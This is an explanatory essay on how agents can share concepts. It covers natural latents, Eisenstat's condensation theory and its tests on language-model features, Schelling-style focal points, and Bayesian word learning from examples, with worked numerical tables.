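The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because a coin's flips are independent given its bias. The majority is nearly redundant, because the two batches give different majorities only about 2% of the time, in cases where the bias is close to one half. After seeing the second batch, Carol would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first.

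A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves serious doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of the range. The doubt there is roughly one bit, and 6% of one bit is 0.06 bits.

With a mediation error of 0 and a redundancy error of 0.058 for each batch, the theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The first batch determines the first majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is 0 and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the bias and always guessed the likelier majority would be wrong a little over 1% of the time.

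The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Someone who already knows that the flips were mostly heads can still learn from 900 heads in the first batch that the second probably had about 900 too. By a rough calculation, the two batches have 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. So someone can nearly always work out the majority from the bias, but can't work out the bias from the majority alone.

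### A bit copied with mistakes

Some pairs of observations share a lot of information but have no natural latent. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and records the result as X₁, and a clerk then copies it as X₂, making an error 10% of the time. Seeing the copy reduces uncertainty about the original from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 10% chance of error, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

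Information theorists have two other measures of what a pair of observations has in common. The *Gács–Körner common information* is the highest entropy of any variable that one person can compute from X₁ alone and another from X₂ alone, with both always getting the same answer. Here it is zero. An original "heads" can be copied as "heads" or "tails", so the variable must have the same value for both copies. An original "tails" can also be copied as either, so the variable must have that value for it too. The variable is therefore a constant, which has zero entropy.

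The *Wyner common information* is the least information about the pair that a variable can contain while still making X₁ and X₂ independent. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) gives the best variable for this case. It is a hidden fair bit W, which differs from the original with probability a₁ and from the copy with the same probability, independently:

a₁ = ½(1 − √(1 − 2a₀))

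The clerk's error rate is a₀ = 0.1, so a₁ is about 0.053. The original and the copy differ when exactly one of them departs from W, which happens 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 = 10% of the time, matching the clerk's error rate. The pair has 1.47 bits of entropy. Once W is known, 0.30 bits remain in each of the original and the copy, so W contains 1.47 − 0.60 = 0.87 bits about the pair.

| Pair of observations | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Natural latent |
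|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bit and a perfect copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | the bit |
| Two random 20-bit strings, identical in the first 10 places and independent in the rest | 10 | 10 | 10 | the first 10 bits |
| Fair bit and a copy with 10% errors | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | none |

The Gács–Körner measure is never larger than the mutual information, which is never larger than the Wyner measure, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. If Λ is a natural latent, one person can compute it from X₁ alone and another from X₂ alone, so the Gács–Körner measure is at least H(Λ). The observations are also independent given Λ, so the Wyner measure is at most H(Λ). All three measures must therefore equal H(Λ). Conversely, if the Gács–Körner measure equals the mutual information, the variable that both people can compute accounts for all the information the observations share. The observations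 are then independent given that variable, so it is a natural latent.

The noisy copy is an example of agents who agree about every observation but have different concepts. One agent can treat the original as the latent variable, another the copy, and a third the hidden bit W. All three make identical predictions about the pair. But knowing the copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original, and knowing W leaves 0.30 bits, so no agent can compute another's latent variable exactly from its own.

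The Gács–Körner measure is a poor guide to approximate sharing because it is zero for any error rate between 0 and 100%. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, instead add up the errors in the two redundancy conditions and the mediation condition. A constant is perfectly redundant, so its only error is the mutual information between the original and the copy, 0.53 bits here. Using the original as the latent variable gives perfect mediation, and the only error is the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original that remain after seeing the copy. No function of the pair does better in this case. If the clerk made one mistake in a thousand, the error would be 0.011 bits, and the original bit would be a natural latent for most purposes.

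### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee holds in only one direction unless both latent variables are natural. Otto can work out the species from the individual male, but Iris can't work out which male it was from the species. His latent variable mediates between the recording and the photograph, but it contains details that neither is sure to reveal.

The theorem also shows that a translation exists without giving Otto a way to find it. When Iris says "species", he has to work out which observations she is talking about and which grouping of his males she means. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work this out.

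If the conditions hold exactly, a natural latent is easy to find. Otto can draw a grid with a row for every recording and a column for every photograph, and mark each combination that occurs. He then joins any two marks that share a row or a column. If this produces four separate blocks, the block label is the largest variable that both observations determine, and he only has to check that song and plumage are independent within each block. But one misfiled photograph can join two blocks, so this method doesn't work on noisy data.

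*Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* proves that computing Wyner's measure is NP-hard. This means there is probably no fast method for the related problem of finding Wyner's variable in every noisy case. The result concerns the worst cases of finding the smallest mediator for any pair of observations, so agents may still be able to find the natural latents that matter to them.

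Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some information can be determined with certainty from either observation and the observations are otherwise unrelated, which is rare outside made-up examples. The theorem doesn't establish how often good approximate ones occur in the world, which is an empirical question. The bounds also assume that the agents make exactly the same predictions about the observations, and small differences can sometimes cause large failures.

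The theorem solves only part of Quine's problem. It doesn't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, because it treats latent variables that contain the same information as the same variable. It does explain what was wrong with "the centre of space" in Poincaré's example. The centre isn't a function of the observations, so it fails the redundancy condition.

### When the observations don't settle the latent variable

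Strong redundancy is hard to satisfy for a quantity like the bias of Carol's coin. Even after 1,000 flips, she knows the bias only to within a few percentage points, so the later decimal places remain completely uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell offer the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, but it meets their entropy condition only after some rounding.

Their earlier work used a weaker definition. A *stochastic* natural latent still has to mediate, but the observations needn't determine it. It is enough that anyone who has seen one observation learns almost nothing more about the latent variable from the other:

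I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

The observations do determine a *deterministic* natural latent. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates how this differs from a stochastic one, using a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both change at the same temperature, the mirror and the skin give the same information about the temperature, but neither reveals its exact value. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, and whether it is above the changeover point is a deterministic one.

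*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that under the weaker definition, Otto could reproduce Iris's latent variable only with the help of random noise, so his value would have the right probabilities but might not match hers. The argument also assumes that the two agents' latent variables are connected only through the data. However, stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in a dataset, because you can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

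It would therefore be useful to know that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to prove in the exact case because the block label from Otto's grid always works. The approximate case has been very hard. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August. Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours checking it and found that one step could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair that step, so they withdrew the proof.

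Alfred and Jeremy still thought the claim was true. They searched numerically for pairs of observations where the best deterministic latent variable was much worse than the best stochastic one. In the worst case they found, the deterministic variable's total error was about 1.82 times the stochastic one's, but they had no general proof.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a note announcing a new proof, a year after the first. Lorell produced it in August 2026 with the help of language models, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. The proof shows that some deterministic latent variable always has a total error no more than a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and contributors have since reported reducing it to 96.

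This answers the question in principle, but a factor of 96 is too large to be very useful yet. A constant has a total error equal to the mutual information, so the result improves on a constant only when the stochastic error is less than about 1% of the mutual information. For Carol's two batches, that limit is 0.04 bits. But the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, because each batch provides roughly half a bit of information about the bias that the other doesn't, however long the batches are.

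Carol can do much better by rounding the share of heads in the first batch, recording only which tenth of the range it falls in. By a rough calculation, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.44 bits of uncertainty about her answer, and her answer leaves about 1 bit of the connection between the batches unexplained. The total is 1.4 bits, compared with 3.9 for a constant. Finer bands would explain more of the connection, but the two batches would fall in different bands more often.

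## Can agents share a whole system of concepts?

Iris has many concepts about nightjars. Some concern a single sighting, some everything one male does in a season, and some the whole species. The theorem on natural latents handles one latent variable at a time. An agent could apply it separately to each group of observations, but the theorem wouldn't show how the resulting variables relate to each other.

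Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, from his 2025 paper of that name, covers a whole system of concepts. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) seeks to explain why people can learn language from one another and why separately trained neural networks develop partly corresponding internal representations. His answer is an approximate uniqueness theorem. If two agents organise the same information well enough, their systems of latent variables must nearly match.

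### Notebooks at an information desk

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) uses an information desk to explain the theory. The clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions guests may ask. A guest asks all his questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much the clerk has to think.

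Suppose guests ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained differential equations, the clerk would carry the same explanation twice for a guest who asked about both. Putting the explanation in a third notebook, tagged with both subjects, avoids this duplication. Compressing the whole library into one file would save shelf space, but the clerk would have to unpack everything to answer any question.

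In the mathematical version, the answers are *given variables*, X₁ to Xₙ, which can be observations or concepts that the agent already has. The notebooks are latent variables. Each latent Y_A has a scope A, the set of given variables it *contributes* to. The latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it.

The *simple score* for a set of questions B is the total entropy of all the latents whose scopes overlap B. The *conditioned score* is lower, because it counts only what each latent adds to the latents above it, meaning those whose scopes include all of A and more:

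S(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents above Y_A), summed over every A that overlaps B

This is fair because whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, he also fetches the ones above it. No score can be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

Kirchner (2026) works through a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then independently "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One way to store the words is to write each in its own notebook. Another is to write the topic in a notebook tagged with all three words, and one more bit in each word's own notebook to pick between the topic's two words. A third mistakenly tags the topic's notebook with only the second and third words, so the first word's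 notebook has to contain the whole word.

| Words asked about | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Separate notebooks | Shared topic | Misfiled topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second and third | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| First and either other | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the shared topic is perfect, but separate notebooks do just as well for guests who ask about only one word. The theory therefore depends on guests who ask several questions at once.

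### Thirty-six points on a map

A larger example has 36 numbered points in two groups, each with two clusters of nine points. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

A grid with invented sizes makes the bits easy to count. Each group lies in one of 64 large squares, which takes 6 bits to specify. Each cluster lies in one of 16 medium squares within its group's large square, which takes 4 more bits. A medium square contains a four-by-four block of cells, and the shape selects either the middle four or the four along either diagonal. Choosing among these three equally likely shapes takes about 1.6 bits. Each point falls at random in one of the four selected cells, which takes 2 bits.

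Three agents could model these points in different ways:

- A *sequential* model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Its first latent is simply the first point, which contributes to all 36.
- A *single-vector* model generates the whole map from one long code, as some neural networks do.
- A *hierarchical* model has a latent for the shape, one for each group's square, one for each cluster's square, and one for each point's cell.

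| Points asked about | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Sequential | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 12.9 | 12.9 | 101.6 | 13.6 |
| The last | 12.9 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 13.6 |
| The last cluster | 29.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 29.6 |
| All 36 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 | 101.6 |

All three agents assign the same probability to every possible map, so no observation could tell them apart, which is the situation that worried Quine. Total length can't tell them apart either, since each needs 101.6 bits for the full map. But they differ greatly in how much they have to look up to answer a question about one point.

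The hierarchical model still uses 0.67 bits too many for a single point, because the clerk fetches the shape and one point doesn't always determine it. A point in a corner cell must come from a diagonal cluster, but a point in one of the middle cells is compatible with two shapes.

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. First, each given variable in a latent's scope must determine that latent on its own. Second, each latent must be independent of all other latents except those below it, once the latents above it are known.

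### Translating between perfect systems

Suppose Iris and Otto each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables. By Eisenstat's comparison theorem, for every scope A, Iris's latent for A and all her latents above it can be computed from Otto's latent for A and all his latents above it, and vice versa.

The proof extends the argument for natural latents. Take the scope {1, 2}.

1. Iris's system is perfect, so X₁ alone determines all her latents that contribute to both X₁ and X₂. So does X₂ alone.
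2. In Otto's system, one bundle of latents determines X₁ and another determines X₂. The bundles are independent once one knows the latents they have in common.
3. Those common latents therefore mediate between X₁ and X₂. By the p = p² argument, they determine anything that X₁ and X₂ each determine, including Iris's latents from step 1.

For a larger scope, one repeats the argument, adding one given variable at a time.

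The theorem must include the latents above because a single notebook may make no sense without them. In Kirchner's example, Iris could use the first word's private bit to distinguish "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while Otto uses his to distinguish "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Both systems are perfect. Iris can't use her bit alone to help guess Otto's, but if she also knows the topic, she can work out the word and then his bit.

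Green and grue are related in the same way. If both agents place the date of a stone's first examination above its colour, their systems are equivalent under the theorem, so it gives no reason to prefer "green".

### Natural latents as a special case

A natural latent gives the simplest perfect condensation that has any shared content. In the valley with four species, Iris can file the species in a notebook tagged with both the recording and the photograph, and file the remaining detail of each in its own notebook. Nothing lies above the species, so the comparison theorem reduces to the result that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other.

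The errors correspond as well. If Λ is only approximately natural, this arrangement costs too much by

S(B) − H(X_B) = H(Λ | X_B) + (the dependence that remains among the variables in B once Λ is known)

The uncertainty about Λ is a redundancy error, and the remaining dependence is a mediation error.

An agent can also construct a weaker kind of natural latent from a perfect condensation by collecting every latent that contributes to more than one given variable. The collection mediates, but it is only weakly redundant, meaning that the given variables still determine it when any one of them is left out. On the map, the collection consists of the shape, the group squares and the cluster squares. When one point is missing, the other 35 almost always reveal all of these, but a single point in the first cluster reveals nothing about where the fourth cluster lies.

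Condensation goes beyond Wentworth and Lorell by giving each level its own latent, and it still guarantees translation when the system is perfect. A single natural latent for the whole map would miss most of its structure, because a latent that can be recovered from each of the 36 points alone could contain nothing about where any cluster lay. Demski also notes that condensation has a place for information that contributes to only one given variable, which a natural latent leaves out.

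### What survives when the systems are imperfect

Perfect condensation is very demanding because each observation alone must determine every latent that contributes to it. The map's shape does not meet this condition, although five points leave only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the shape on average.

Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) therefore defines *almost perfect condensation* by three conditions. First, the number of latents is limited. Second, any set of given variables that includes enough of a latent's scope nearly determines that latent. Third, two sets of latents, each containing every latent above its members, are nearly independent given the latents they share. A low conditioned score implies the second and third conditions, but it doesn't limit the number of latents.

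How well two such systems match depends on whether their latents are *well separated*, meaning roughly that any two scopes differ by more than a few given variables.

| Well-separated systems | How the latents match |
|---|---|
| Both | Each latent has one counterpart |
| Only one | Each latent in the separated system corresponds to a group in the other |
| Neither | A small set of latents in one system nearly determines each latent in the other |

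Eisenstat describes these results informally and is still looking for the best way to state them.

In his artificial example, someone draws several biased dice from a bag and rolls each one many times, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. If the dice contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations, their biases are the latents of an almost perfect condensation. Two agents who condensed these sums well would both end up with something like a variable for each die, even though neither had seen a die rolled alone.

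A random walk has no such natural units. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each left or right with equal probability. Iris remembers his position at step 500, then at a point within each half, and so on. Otto does the same but starts with step 480. By a rough calculation, the position at step 500 has 5.5 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the position at step 480 reduces this only to 3.2. Otto's finer memories from around step 500 reduce it further. He therefore needs several of his concepts to recover one of hers, even though neither of them has divided the walk incorrectly.

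Concepts of similar size cause a related problem. An agent might use one latent for the rough shape of a tree and another for the shape of a branch. Samples from the rest of the tree are enough to recover the tree's shape if the branch is small, but not if the branch is a third of the tree. It then becomes hard to separate the tree's shape from the branch's, and two agents could reasonably do so differently.

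### Two switches and a lamp

For some information there is no good condensation at all. Demski traces this to *interaction information*, which can be negative.

Suppose two switches control the lamp on a staircase, so that the lamp is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The lamp's state is the exclusive-or of the two switches. Any one of the three variables has 1 bit of entropy, and any two have 2 bits. All three together also have 2 bits, because any two determine the third.

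In a perfect condensation of three variables, the entropy of the notebook tagged with all three must equal their interaction information:

H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁, X₃) − H(X₂, X₃) + H(X₁, X₂, X₃)

For Kirchner's three words, this is 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 bit, which is the topic. For the switches and the lamp, it is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit. A notebook can't contain a negative number of bits, so the switches and the lamp have no perfect condensation.

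Some imperfect arrangements are nearly as good as possible, but they differ from one another. If Iris keeps a separate notebook for each variable, she uses 3 bits instead of 2 when someone asks about all three, and otherwise uses the right number. If Otto also tags each switch's notebook with the lamp and works out the lamp from the switches, he uses 1 bit too many only when someone asks about the lamp alone. A third agent could treat one switch and the lamp as basic and derive the other switch. The score doesn't favor Otto's system over the third agent's, although most people would say that the switches control the lamp.

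### Trying the score on language models

Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but gives no procedure for finding one. Searching every arrangement is infeasible because the number of possible scopes doubles with each given variable added. Kirchner instead extracted candidate concepts from small language models and used the conditioned score to compare the extraction methods.

One method was a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal state using many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the state varies most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

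On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also beat the other methods on the openings of children's stories. But principal component analysis did best on a task in which GPT-2, an early language model, had to recognise that a word was repeating the first word of a list.

The likely reason is that the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. Each of the autoencoder's features detected one word, such as "gym", so it was active about 2% of the time. Four such features contain about 0.56 bits of information. Each feature from principal component analysis was active for about 20% of the words, so four of them can contain up to 2.9 bits.

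These results suggest that the score measures something useful about a set of concepts, but they are not evidence that agents converge on the same concepts. Kirchner hasn't tested whether two systems that both score well contain the same concepts. One way to test this would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and compare their features.

The tags also depend on what the agent wants them for. Kirchner points out that tagging the topic with the words it helps the network predict leaves out the first word, because the network predicts that word before it has any evidence of the topic. This produces the misfiled system in the table, whereas tagging the topic with the words it is about produces the perfect system.

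### Is there one correct set of concepts?

Demski likes the theory but doubts that it is a good model of how agents think, because it ignores how much computation it takes to translate between concepts. Someone who knows the product of two large prime numbers has all the information needed to find them, so the theory treats the product and the pair of primes as the same concept. But an agent who can't factor the product can't translate it into the primes.

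Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. It isn't obvious why guests should ask several questions at once, since "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as one question. It also isn't obvious why the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. If the top notebook could direct him to exactly what he needed, the most efficient system would compress each answer separately, and no notebook would contain a shared idea.

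Counting storage space as well would make shared notebooks worthwhile again. But the best system would then depend on how much weight storage is given relative to retrieval, and two agents who weigh them differently might organise the same information differently. The comparison theorem doesn't cover that case.

A version of the theory that uses strings of text instead of entropies has a further difficulty. Gillen, in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, considers a random binary string in which 70% of the digits are ones. Knowing the 70% should help, because 1,000 such digits contain only about 881 bits of information. But a notebook can't be shorter than one bit, so giving each digit its own notebook takes at least 1,000 bits, and recording the 70% saves nothing. Gillen suggests a repair that he attributes to Eisenstat, in which the top notebook assigns probabilities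 to the contents of the others, and the number of bits counted for each notebook depends on its probability.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer an intersubjective theory, in which agents can share concepts without any system being the correct one. Demski observes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference. The theorem implies that a perfect condensation, when one exists, is unique apart from differences in how agents encode it.

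But it is unique only for a particular set of given variables, and the theorem assumes that both agents start with the same set. Kirchner's experiments illustrate how much the choice of variables matters. On 12-word stretches taken at random from web pages, no method improved on separate notebooks by more than about 0.1 bits. The text presumably had plenty of structure, but the given variables were word positions, and "the third word" of a random stretch has no stable role. Agents that asked about subjects and verbs might find shared concepts in the same text.

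## How can agents settle on the same class from a few examples?

Two agents with matching concepts still have to find out which concept the other means. Iris can point to a bird and say a name, but she can't point to a class, and any bird belongs to many classes. Otto has to guess which class she means, and Iris has to choose an example that will lead him to guess correctly. They want the same result, and each one's best move depends on what the other will do, so salience is a coordination problem.

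### Choosing what a stranger will choose

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had arranged nothing beforehand. Any place would do, provided both chose it. The most popular answer was Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, one that each person expects the other to expect them to choose. The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks conversation needs something similar. In a passage quoted in *Perspective taking in a novel signaling task*, he says that speakers rely on mutual knowledge and also on "what leaps out of the common ground".

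Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people can do this deliberately. They asked one group simply to name any flower, year, colour or positive number. They asked each person in another group to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most popular answers, with percentages that fit groups of 88 and 90 people. The figures below use these percentages to estimate the chance that two people picked at random from the same group would agree. They are minimums because they leave out the rarer answers.

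| Question | Top answer, free choice | Top answer, trying to match | Chance of agreeing, free | Chance of agreeing, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | rose (35%) | rose (67%) | 16% | 47% |
| Year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | 2% | 39% |
| Colour | blue (39%) | red (59%) | 27% | 42% |
| Number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | 3% | 21% |

People agreed much more often when they tried to, and for three of the four questions they did so by choosing a different answer from the one they gave when they weren't trying to agree. Few people think of 1 when asked for a number, but it is easy to single out because it is the first positive whole number. The answer that stands out to two people individually can therefore differ from the one that stands out when they are trying to agree.

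The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that salience gives a rational player no reason to act. If red stands out to both of us, I should choose it only if you will, and you should choose it only if I will, and so on without end. Geurts replies that real people don't reason forever, and that it is rational to take this into account. If some players say whatever comes to mind, the others have a reason to guess what that will be. This can't be the full explanation, though, because a player who correctly guessed what people say when they answer freely would have answered "blue".

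Players seem to look for a rule that picks out a single option, and which rule they use depends on the options. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden studied rules such as choosing the odd one out or the most typical item. If everyone had used the same rule, any of these rules would have produced more agreement when the set of options was restricted than when it was unrestricted, but people tended to use different rules for the two kinds of set.

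### Conventions and precedents

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's games to explain how words can have meanings without anyone having agreed on them. Suppose a telephone call cuts off. One person should call back and the other should wait, but it doesn't matter who does which. If the original caller has always called back, everyone expects this to continue and so has a reason to go along with it. Roughly, Lewis defines a *convention* as a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem that people follow because they expect others to, even though another way would have worked as well. People must also know this about one another.

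*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces the theory back to David Hume as well as to Schelling. Hume's problem of induction matters here because a precedent only helps if people agree on what counts as doing the same thing again, and any past behaviour resembles a new situation in countless ways. Lewis acknowledged that precedents would be useless if people didn't happen to notice the same similarities. Conventions can therefore give a class its name, but they can't fully explain why people have the class.

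### Two strangers in a bar

Wentworth and Lorell apply Schelling's idea to classes. A customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a picture of it, and brings what the customer expected. But if the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender sorted them by strength, a customer who wanted a blue drink might get a pink one with the same alcohol content. Giving more examples is a slow way to prevent this misunderstanding. With eight drinks there are 256 possible classes. Half of them include the drink the customer pointed to, and each further example only halves the number again.

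Both characters are *Solomonoff inductors*, idealised learners that consider every computer program that could have produced their observations and give more weight to shorter ones. For such learners, Wentworth and Lorell replace entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

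Let the strings x₁ to xₙ describe the individual drinks. A string Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: Λ plus a separate string φᵢ for each drink is about the shortest way to describe all the drinks together.
- *Redundancy*: for each drink taken alone, Λ plus some φᵢ is about the shortest way to describe that drink.

Suppose four glasses of stout share a 1,000-bit recipe, and each has 300 bits of detail of its own, such as the pattern of its bubbles. If Λ is the recipe, describing all four glasses takes 2,200 bits and describing any one takes 1,300, so Λ meets both conditions. If Λ contained only half the recipe, every φᵢ would have to repeat the other half, and describing all four would take 3,700 bits. If Λ contained the first glass's bubbles as well as the recipe, describing all four would still take 2,200 bits, but describing the second glass alone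 would take 1,600, so Λ would fail the redundancy condition.

The theorem has the same form as before. If Λ mediates to within ε bits and Λ′ is redundant to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here x is the whole collection of strings. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor, and the logarithm covers bookkeeping such as recording each string's length. If the customer and the bartender each have a natural latent for stout, a short program converts either one into the other. The bartender makes a new glass by combining his recipe with fresh random detail, and the result also fits the customer's recipe.

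This settles what "stout" is once both have grouped the stouts together. To agree on the groups, they both look for a way to sort the drinks so that each group has a natural latent with something in it and the groups are independent. Independence means that describing the groups together takes about as many bits as describing them separately. If such a sorting exists, there is only one:

1. Two drinks in the same group share the information in that group's latent.
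2. Two drinks in different groups share no information.
3. Draw a line between every two drinks that share information. The lines connect everything within a group and never run between groups.
4. Whether two drinks share information depends on the drinks, so the customer and the bartender draw the same lines.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 form one group, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third. Only one group contains drink 7, so when the customer points to it, that single example is enough to identify the group.

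### What the strangers already share

The story assumes that the customer and the bartender see the same individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their most egregious simplification. This means that both already divide the room into the same glasses. Quine's linguist could not assume such agreement about rabbits. It also means that both have the same information about each glass. If the customer could only see the drinks and the bartender could only taste them, they would be working from different strings, much as Iris and Otto work from feathers and songs.

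The two inductors must also have the same background knowledge. All the drinks are liquids in glasses, so no two are strictly independent. The groups become independent only when both inductors set aside the same general knowledge about drinks. Wentworth and Lorell suspect that natural latents organise this background knowledge too, which would help, but they haven't shown it. The inductors also use the same programming language. If they didn't, the errors would grow by the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

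Some sets of drinks can't be sorted in a way that meets the conditions. For example, a gin and tonic shares information with both a glass of gin and a glass of tonic, so the lines connect all three, although the gin and the tonic share none with each other. The strangers then can't use the argument to choose a sorting. Stout and pale ale cause a similar difficulty because they have more in common with each other than either has with vodka.

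Small errors within a group do little harm, because any two glasses of stout are enough to determine the latent. But Wentworth and Lorell don't say how close to independent two groups must be, and two inductors with different cut-offs could sort the drinks differently. No real agent could follow the procedure exactly either, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string.

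### Why three Dalmatians are better than one

Most words belong to classes that overlap. A Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal, and pointing to one doesn't rule out any of the three. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose that learners resolve this by asking how likely the examples would be under each meaning. If a speaker picks examples at random from the class h, the probability of n particular examples is

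p(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

as long as they all belong to h, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*. It favours the smallest class that contains all the examples, and favours it more strongly as the examples accumulate.

Suppose a town has 100 dogs, of which 10 are Dalmatians. A learner hears the new word "fep" and at first thinks it is nine times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". Each time someone calls a Dalmatian a fep, the odds that the word means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog" are multiplied by ten, because a particular Dalmatian is ten times as likely to be the example if the word covers only 10 animals instead of 100.

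| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds of "Dalmatian" to "dog" | Probability that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 111 to 1 | 0.9% |

A learner who only ruled out impossible meanings would learn nothing from the second and third Dalmatians, because "fep" could still mean either "dog" or "Dalmatian". In the Bayesian account, three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant "dog".

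This works only if the learner starts with a short list of plausible meanings. If every possible set of dogs were equally plausible, the size principle would always favour the set containing just the examples, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new. Two learners therefore need similar lists to reach the same class quickly. Xu and Tenenbaum built their model's list from people's ratings of how similar the objects were, so the model starts from shared classes and explains how learners choose among them.

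They tested the idea with a puppet, Mr. Frog, who speaks another language and wants help picking out objects. In one experiment, 22 adults saw photographs of one or three examples and then chose from 24 other objects. In another, 36 children aged three and four answered yes-or-no questions about toys. The table shows the percentage of matching objects to which participants extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.

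| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The children who saw one toy heard its name three times, so hearing the word more often doesn't explain why three examples narrowed its meaning. Children were less willing than adults to extend a word from one terrier to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire the habit of doing so by learning how words usually work.

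### How well has the result held up?

In 2011, Spencer and colleagues found that the effect disappeared or even reversed when they showed adults the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 people, varying the details in which the earlier studies differed. They reproduced both the original effect and Spencer's result, and traced the disagreement mainly to the order of the trials. When people saw the single examples first, the effect was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. When people saw the sets of three first, it was close to zero or slightly negative. Lewis and Frank think these people still had the sets of three in mind when they saw a single example. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1)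 or identical exemplars (2)*, had also found the effect with both kinds of timing in an unpublished replication with 511 people.

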